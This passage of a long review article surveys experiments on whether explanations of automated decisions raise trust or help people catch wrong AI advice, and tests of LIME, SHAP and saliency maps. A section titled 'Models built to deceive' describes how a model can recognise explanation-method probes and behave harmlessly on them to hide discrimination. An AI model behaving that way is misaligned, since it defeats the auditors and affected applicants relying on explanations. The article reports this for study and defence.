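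With ten people per group, this is only a hint. A split as uneven as four to none would occur by chance about one time in 11. All the participants had a background in computing, and the app was a mock-up that gave everyone the same recommendations. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk task to match Langer's small favour, so their result might not extend to decisions such as refusing a loan. They take seriously the AI researcher Adrian Weller's worry that a company might use empty explanations as "a psychological tool to soothe users".

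Henning and Langenbach's experiment, which was far larger and used more serious decisions, partly confirms the effect. A reference to "applicable regulations" raised perceived fairness, but for automated decisions the increase was only about a quarter of that from a stated cause, so people evidently can tell the difference when judging a refusal.

Some bad explanations lower acceptance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether a song was a Eurovision Song Contest winner or loser. Some participants saw an AI's prediction with a bogus explanation, which was plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019),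 Nourani, Kabir and colleagues tested a system that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to people, they underestimated its accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

These results are compatible with those from the diet app. Its explanation, "The algorithm takes them into account", makes no claim that a user could dispute. People can dispute an explanation of a song's success or a picture's contents, because they have opinions about the song and can look at the picture. The university's rule about grades may have failed for the same reason. A company that only wanted its decisions accepted would then do best to give a reason that is either convincing or too vague to check.

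### When more detail lowered trust

The experiment most often cited against too much detail in explanations began with a dispute in a university class. Some students had got lower homework grades because their teaching assistant marked more harshly. The instructor promised to correct for this statistically, and the students calmed down. Then the instructor published the original and adjusted grades, and the students were upset again.

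Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested the effect of explanations on 103 people taking an online course, who marked one another's essays. Software then adjusted the marks to correct for graders who were too strict, too lenient or unreliable. The grades were real and counted towards a certificate. One group saw only their grade. A second also read that an algorithm had corrected it for bias and inaccuracy. A third saw the grade and this explanation, along with the mark each grader had given them and the adjustments.

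Everyone had also graded their own essay, so Kizilcec could identify those whose final grade was more than two points below what they had given themselves. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, depended on whether people were disappointed:

| | Grade only | Explanation of the procedure | Explanation and individual marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grade than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About the grade expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

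Explaining the procedure raised trust among disappointed students, and adding the marks removed the gain. Kizilcec concluded that designers should offer neither too little transparency nor too much. But each cell of the table contains only part of a group of 30 to 39 people. The explanation also closed the gap between disappointed and satisfied students partly because trust was about half a point lower among the satisfied students who received it. Kizilcec treats this half-point difference as noise, and it may well be, but then noise could also explain part of the 0.7-point rise among the disappointed.

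It is also doubtful that the amount of detail was what mattered. The shorter explanation was already technical, referring to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The longer one added a different kind of information by showing students how far their graders had disagreed and what the software had done to their marks. Kizilcec thinks this may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result, and students did report understanding less. But some may have lost trust because the marks looked arbitrary, which could have been a sensible response.

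Henning and Langenbach found the opposite, as people put the most trust in the longest and most individual letters. But these letters stated a single clear reason, whereas Kizilcec's students got a set of figures and had to work out for themselves whether the result was fair. The European Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in CK's case.

### The average of 90 studies

Results vary widely between experiments. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

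A correlation this small can still matter. Suppose half of a large group gets explanations, and the whole group is then split into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. With a correlation of 0.196, about 58% of the people who got explanations would be in the more trusting half, compared with 42% of those who did not. An organisation that sends out thousands of decisions would notice the difference, but it could not predict any particular recipient's trust from whether they got an explanation.

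The narrow interval describes only the average correlation. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given their estimate of the variance of those differences (0.009), the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. Explanations may therefore do nothing for trust in one setting and increase it a good deal in another, and the average gives a designer little idea of which to expect.

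There are also problems with the studies included in the average. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 of the 90 as having measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. A study can include interviews and still report numbers, but they do not explain how they got a correlation from each of these. Seventeen of the studies were about data governance and ethics. They also do not separate experiments that randomly assigned people to receive explanations from surveys that asked the same people how explainable and how trustworthy a system seemed. In such surveys, people who like a system may simply rate it highly on both.

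The paper also has smaller careless inconsistencies. It calls the correlation "moderate" in the summary and weak in the results, and later gives a slightly different estimate of 0.194 with a different interval. The overall finding is still a modest positive link, but the estimate isn't reliable to the second decimal place.

A high correlation between explanation and trust would not necessarily be desirable. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that interpretable models can cause distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". If half of the systems in a set of studies were bad, and honest explanations let people see this, trust would rise for the good systems and fall for the bad ones. The average correlation might then be zero even though every explanation had worked as it should.

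### Imagined refusals and real ones

The losses in Henning and Langenbach's experiment (a daycare place) and Claudy's (a lawsuit) were hypothetical. People with something at stake might read an explanation more carefully and look harder for faults in it, or they might be too angry to care about it. Of the three experiments, only Kizilcec's had real consequences, and the explanation improved trust only among people who were disappointed. This suggests that people could react more strongly to real refusals than to imaginary ones, but the study was small and concerned essay grades.

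Participants in the experiments also read a short, clear text with little to distract them. Henning and Langenbach excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, whereas a person who opens an official letter at home may stop reading after the word "rejected". The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves, for decisions with clear criteria. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that nobody knows how well such reasons would work when a decision involves discretion or when a system relies on correlations, as most credit scores do. Their result shows how much an authority could gain from giving a good reason when it has one.

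Everyone in these two experiments lost, so the results also cannot show how much an explanation matters compared with winning. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues examined the effect of the outcome on 329 people who were allocated topics for a university course. The procedure was the same for everyone, but some believed a lecturer had allocated the topics and others believed an AI had. Their views depended on whether they liked the result, not on who they thought had decided. An explanation may make a refusal easier to accept without coming close to making up for it.

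Trust can also depend on factors outside any explanation of the decision. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to develop a digital tool that showed them their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but it did little to change their willingness to use the tool. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

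Courts and public offices could provide better evidence by explaining some of their real decisions and not others, and then counting appeals. Little of this data exists, at least in Britain. A review of AI in the justice system found that organisations measure its efficiency but not whether it helps people with their legal problems, as Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*.

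### Fewer appeals

Claudy and colleagues present the lower intention to appeal as a sign of greater legitimacy. Fewer appeals would help a court with a long backlog, but whether they are good for the people who lost depends on whether the decisions were right. For example, a borrower whose file wrongly records a missed payment needs an explanation that makes an appeal more likely.

Suppose an authority refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and corrects every mistake that somebody appeals against. It could send three kinds of letter, with these invented results:

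| Letter | Appeals from the 900 rightly refused | Appeals from the 100 wrongly refused | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Empty reason | 342 | 38 | 380 |
| Faithful reason | 300 | 80 | 380 |

The empty reason and the faithful reason reduce appeals by the same amount, but the empty one leaves 62 mistakes uncorrected, 12 more than giving no reason. The faithful one leaves only 20, because the people who were wrongly refused can see what went wrong. Someone who looked only at the total number of appeals, or at average ratings of fairness, would think the two letters equally good.

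To tell them apart, an experiment has to include mistaken decisions. Half of the participants could read a letter that gives a reason contradicted by the applicant's file, such as a missed payment when the applicant had missed none. A good explanation should then raise acceptance among people whose refusals were correct and lower it among people whose refusals were mistaken. Henning and Langenbach seem to have come near this by accident in the case of the university's grade limit, where the more informative letter did worse than the empty one. They had no reason to treat that as a success, because every refusal in their experiment was supposed to be correct.

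## Experiments on whether explanations help people use advice well

A doctor or loan officer who uses an advisory system still has to make the decision, whereas someone who receives a refusal can only accept or challenge it. The doctor or loan officer therefore needs to know when the advice is wrong. If researchers know the right answers, they can test experimentally whether explanations help with this. They give all participants the same advice, add explanations for some, and compare how many correct decisions each group makes.

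### Trusting more and deciding worse

Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 decisions. One user always follows its advice and gets 80 right. Another follows 75 of the 80 correct recommendations and corrects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, getting 90 right. The second user trusts the adviser less but performs better, and comes much closer to appropriate reliance, with five cases of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and five of under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

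The total can also mislead, because it can rise even as the user gets worse at spotting errors. A third user might follow 70 of the correct recommendations and correct 10 of the wrong ones, for a total of 80. If the adviser then adds explanations that make all its advice sound convincing, the user might follow 78 of the correct recommendations but correct only 4 of the wrong ones, for a total of 82.

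Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that much of the early evidence for explanations came from studies in which the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. In one study, people who tried to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with explained advice from an AI. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it.

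### Apartments with too many bathrooms

An interpretable model shows the user its actual calculation, which might make it the best case for explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model of the same form as the lender's rule. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but gave everyone nearly the same predictions.

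In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who had an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented it to exploit a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and so predicted far too high a price. People who saw the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

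The formula was a completely faithful explanation of the model, and the flaw was visible in it. The later experiments suggest that people were too occupied with reading the formula to notice that the apartment was unusual. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note on the screen said that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

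### Beer reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do well just by copying it. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with an AI adviser saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. Each group had around 100 people. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by an expert. Those for the LSAT were short arguments written by an expert, who also argued for the wrong options.

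On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining that answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not clearly improve people's accuracy with the AI's help on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

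The researchers also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the AI's doubtful advice, but their overall score did not improve. A person who doubts an answer must still find the right one, which is especially hard on the LSAT, where rejecting one option leaves three others.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review data and found that the explanations contained little information that people could add to the AI's advice. This is unsurprising, since participants could read the whole review and needed only about 17 seconds to judge it.

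### Clinicians with a biased adviser

Regulatory guidance has recommended explanations as protection against faulty medical AI. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model's advice and some with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, shown as highlighted images.

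Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by about two points, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a reduction of 7.2 points, the top of the statistical range, would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

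The clinicians had a good clue that something was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A highlight shows where a model found its evidence, but the clinician has to work out how the model interpreted that area and whether that makes the advice wrong.

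### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations helped people catch errors. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

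In the first experiment, with 340 people, the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions such as "left, left, up" did not help, although they described the same path. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

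Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a hypothetical example, a correct answer earns 50 cents and a participant values time at 0.3 cents a second. Accepting every suggestion gives the correct answer 80% of the time, so being certain of the answer is worth another 10 cents.

| Way to be certain | Average time | Cost | Worth 10 cents? |
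|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a small maze | 10 seconds | 3 cents | Yes |
| Solve a large maze | 60 seconds | 18 cents | No |
| Check written directions in a large maze | 62 seconds | 18.6 cents | No |
| Check a highlighted path in a large maze | 22 seconds | 6.6 cents | Yes |

The checking times include 12 seconds for the one case in five in which the suggestion is wrong and the participant has to solve the maze. In the small maze, the participant would find the exit without help, so highlighting the path changes little. In the large one, the participant checks the suggestion if the path is highlighted and otherwise accepts it blindly. If a correct answer earned only one cent, being certain of it would be worth 0.2 cents, and the participant would accept every suggestion without checking.

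On this account, an explanation helps when it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applied a similar idea to 29 published results. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not let people verify the answer, people with the AI beat both in only three, and in those three they had also done so without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which weakens the evidence.

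The account still fits most of the older experiments. A list of weights does not show what an apartment is worth, and someone who wants to check highlighted words has to read the review anyway. The account fits the biased medical model less well. Low bone density was a clue that took little effort to check, but clinicians also had to notice it and understand what it meant, much as the apartment buyers had to notice the bathrooms.

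The mazes were also unusually favourable because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken path. A real system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that seems sound.

A highlighted path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind. They are right about mazes, where the path itself proves the answer, but nothing in a loan application can prove that the applicant will repay. The loan officer can only judge whether the reasons the AI gives are good, which is little help in assessing its prediction unless the AI actually used those reasons.

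### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations. In the beer experiment, where scores had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

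Even this average may be too high. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could have been due to chance. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ reliably. Haag did not group the studies by whether an explanation made the answer easier to check, so the average could include some explanations that help considerably and many that do nothing.

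### Doctors and factory inspectors

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public online, but the results with professionals are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of performance and found that explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In one experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding highlighted images to explain the predictions raised accuracy to 88.5%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

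Dermatologists benefited a little more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The average accuracy of the 76 participants rose from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. An earlier experiment with dermatologists had found no gain from adding explanations to advice.

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports better results from two preregistered experiments in which experts inspected manufacturing and medical images using heatmaps. The effort needed to check an explanation may be part of the reason. If a heatmap marks a scratch on a product, the inspector can look there and see whether the scratch is real. But a coloured area on the X-ray of a patient who cannot breathe does not show whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure.

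### Explanations from language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour of explanations. The researchers gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 selected to be right 60% of the time. The 20 people who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by copying it. The 20 who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. They followed more of the right advice (107 of 120 cases, compared with 75) and corrected more of the wrong advice (38 of 80, compared with 22).

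This is a real improvement in appropriate reliance, although the groups were small and people still missed more than half of the errors. Another 20 people, who saw explanations that experts had written for Bansal's experiment, got only 55.5%. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have given readers too little to check.

The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the puzzle first, then an AI's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment on these puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations corrected 16% of its errors. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's text,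 but a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately made checking difficult. They gave high school graduates problems from a demanding engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each group. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces on the way to an answer. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the other figures in the paper:

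| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. Full traces did as well overall as two-sided arguments, and raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. But two-sided arguments were the only explanations that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most where an error would be serious. Nobody did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

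*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance. With explanations in ordinary language, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%, but they corrected wrong advice no more often (37.7% versus 40.0%). More persuasive explanations do not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

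Links to sources look more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they reduced reliance on wrong answers. This fits the idea that people catch more errors when checking takes less effort. Opening a page to confirm a fact is usually less work than researching the question from scratch, as long as the links work and the pages are reliable.

Another option is to have people decide before they see any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with a method that combines independent judgements from people and an AI. The combination was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in some comparisons involving fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were barely better than chance.

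## Whether explanations computed after the decision are true

Loan officers and refused applicants both need faithful explanations, but most post-hoc explanations come from procedures that only run the model on altered inputs and summarise the results. Researchers have tested whether these summaries are true by applying the procedures to models whose workings they already knew. More recently, they have also proved theorems about how much the procedures can reveal.

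### How LIME works

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it explains a single decision:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum, limited to a few features, to the model's outputs. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more in the fitting.

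LIME's explanation consists of the weights in the fitted sum. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts not used in training, so its accuracy gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

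Suppose the lender from the loan example keeps its rule secret but lets LIME query the score. The rule is a weighted sum, so LIME recovers its weights of 2 for income, −3 for debt and −20 for a missed payment. If the lender reveals only approvals and refusals, LIME's result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. When the copies change income by at most 2 and debt by at most 1, and keep the missed payment, none scores above 17. The lender refuses them all, so LIME gives every feature a weight of zero.

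The size of the neighbourhood can even reverse an explanation. Imagine a model that estimates these chances of repayment for people who differ only in income:

| Income | 20 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of repayment | 30% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 70% |

For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros, a line fitted to the model's estimates at 28,000, 30,000 and 32,000 euros falls by one percentage point per thousand euros, while a line fitted at 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 euros rises by two. Each line describes the model fairly over its own range, but an applicant who saw only the first would conclude that a raise would hurt their application.

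Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that explains it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits and showing users the result. LIME also generates its altered copies of the case at random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

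### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, fills in the applicant's values one feature at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on which features were filled in earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

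For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, and each attribution is the weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns 40, owes 8 and, to keep the numbers round, has no missed payments. The table compares the refused applicant with this average and with somebody closer to the threshold, who earns 32, owes 9 and has a clean record:

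| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Applicant closer to the threshold | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −20 | 32 | −4 |
| Debt | 10 | 8 | −6 | 9 | −3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Score | 10 | 56 | −46 | 37 | −27 |

Low income matters exactly as much as the missed payment when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but it accounts for very little of the gap with the other applicant, while the missed payment accounts for about three quarters. A lender that wanted to draw attention away from its harsh penalty for missed payments could choose the first comparison without stating anything false.

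The order in which features are changed matters when they interact. Suppose the lender deducts a further 10 points from anyone who has missed a payment and also earns less than 35. Starting from the average applicant, reducing the income first lowers the score by 20 points, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by 30. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by 20 and the reduced income by 30. SHAP averages each feature's effect across the two orders, so it attributes 25 points of the reduction to each.

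Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties they considered desirable. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof is sound, but it takes the comparison as given, so it cannot show which of the two columns in the table is right. The even split of the extra 10 points is likewise a convention, since nothing in the lender's rule assigns half of that penalty to income.

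An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets, so the usual software only samples them. It also fills in missing features with values from other people, as if all features were independent. This can produce people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

### Models built to deceive

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer could hide a model's discrimination from these two explanation methods. LIME and SHAP learn about a model largely from its behaviour on artificial, unrealistic inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that recognises such inputs and treats them differently. For example, a lender's model could refuse every real applicant from certain postcodes but apply a harmless rule about income and debt to any input that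 looked artificial. The explanations would then mostly describe the harmless rule. The paper demonstrated the technique on data about criminal defendants.

Their result matters most when the person who supplies the explanation has something to hide, as a lender accused of discrimination might. It does not mean that LIME and SHAP usually mislead people about models built in good faith. An auditor could still detect discrimination by a lender by comparing approval rates, as Krishnan suggests. Researchers have also tried to make the methods resist this attack, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

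### Pictures that ignore the network

The usual explanation for an image classifier's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing, but an edge detector would draw a similar outline without any access to the classifier.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once, in a cascade through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot depend on it. In a second test, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn, and compared its maps with those from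 a network trained on the correct labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to both the network's weights and its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) cast doubt on the verdict on guided backpropagation by finding that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. It used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. The results probably differed because, when an image contains a single object, a good map looks much like a mere outline.

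Passing the weight-randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph would be. Developers still use the test as a minimum check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and reported that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably.

### When methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of data scientists said they ran into explanations that contradict one another in their daily work. The paper also develops measures of disagreement and calls for ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

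Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the refused applicant, LIME gives debt a larger weight than income (3 against 2), whereas SHAP, using the average applicant for comparison, gives income a much larger share than debt (20 against 6). Both are right, because LIME's weights measure the effect of another thousand euros, while SHAP's shares reflect how the applicant differs from the average. With an opaque model, though, a data scientist cannot easily work out whether two methods are measuring different things or one of them is wrong.

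*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This may be worthwhile if it makes models smoother and easier to describe. But agreement alone is weak evidence of truth, because two methods that probe a model in similar ways can be wrong in the same way. Training a model to produce particular explanations is also risky, since developers can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless, as Sharma and colleagues showed in 2024.

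### What an explanation rules out

These experiments found faults in particular methods, which better methods might fix. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. They assume that every explanation is exact and honest, and ask how much a person can learn about the model from it.

Günther and colleagues start with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the person already knows. Seeing the model's output for one case rules out every function that would have given a different output, and seeing the explanation rules out every function that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before. They measure complexity by assigning random labels to a sample of cases and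 checking how closely the best function in the set can match them. If the remaining functions can match random labels as well as before, the person has learned nothing substantial from the explanation about how the model treats other cases.

Suppose the refused applicant learns that the score was 10 and that it rises at a rate of 2 points per thousand euros of income. Both of these functions fit that explanation:

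| Income | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 (refused) | 10 (refused) |
| 32 | 14 (refused) | 12 (refused) |
| 35 | 20 (approved) | 7.5 (refused) |
| 40 | 30 (approved) | −20 (refused) |

The straight line is the lender's own rule. The curve is that line minus half the square of the difference between the income and 30, so it has the same value and slope at 30 but never rises above 12. An income of 35 is enough under the line, but no income is enough under the curve. The applicant can work out the whole model from the value and slope at 30 if she knows it is a straight line, but can work out almost nothing about it if it could be any smooth function.

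This kind of explanation can fail even when the function is nearly straight. Suppose the lender's rule also had a ripple only a tenth of a point high that repeated about every 126 euros. The ripple would hardly ever change a decision, but the slope would vary between −3 and 7 points per thousand euros, and an applicant might be told, correctly, that a little more income would lower the score.

Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for four types of explanation. One type, the anchor, is a set of conditions under which the decision is usually or always the same. For the refused applicant, "at least one missed payment, income of 30 or less and debt of 7 or more" is a perfect anchor, because nobody who meets these conditions can score above 19.

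| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope for each feature) | Any differentiable function, or a straight line with small ripples | The slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
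| Perfect anchor | (informative even for trees of any depth) | It covers a region where some cases actually occur |
| Counterfactual found by a local search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth, or the score cannot change faster than a known rate and the explanation includes the new score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | (informative even for these large classes) | The search really has found the closest one |

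Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation of the gradient, which is reasonable when LIME's altered copies of the case stay very close to the original, but less so when they differ widely from it.

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Its attributions depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give everyone else almost any outputs without changing the attributions. The proof assumes that all features vary continuously, so that hardly anyone shares an exact value. It does not strictly cover the lender's data, where many applicants would share a value because most would have zero or one missed payment.

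SHAP is uninformative in this sense even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be deep trees. Yet SHAP reports each feature's contribution to these models exactly, so an explanation can be true and still be uninformative. "Uninformative" is therefore a narrower criticism than it sounds. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of 35 would have led to approval, the same model will approve that applicant at exactly 35 if nothing else changes. But this doesn't guarantee approval at 36, because a complicated model could still refuse someone who earns slightly more.

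Günther and colleagues reply to such objections that an explanation method must be judged by what it reveals across cases, because these methods probe a model at many points. This argument is persuasive for auditors, who want to know how a model treats people in general, but it matters less to an applicant asking about only one decision.

Lenders could fix this by disclosing more about the model. Suppose the lender guarantees that the slope for income never changes by more than 0.1 for each additional thousand euros. At an income of 36, the straight line gives 22 points, and the true score can differ from that by at most 1.8. The applicant therefore knows that 36 is enough, whatever the model's exact shape. Günther and colleagues show that a guarantee covering only the area around the applicant can also make a gradient informative, as long as the slopes are limited everywhere. A lender that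 had checked every income from 35 to 60 could give a similar assurance in ordinary language by saying that it would have approved the applicant at any of them.

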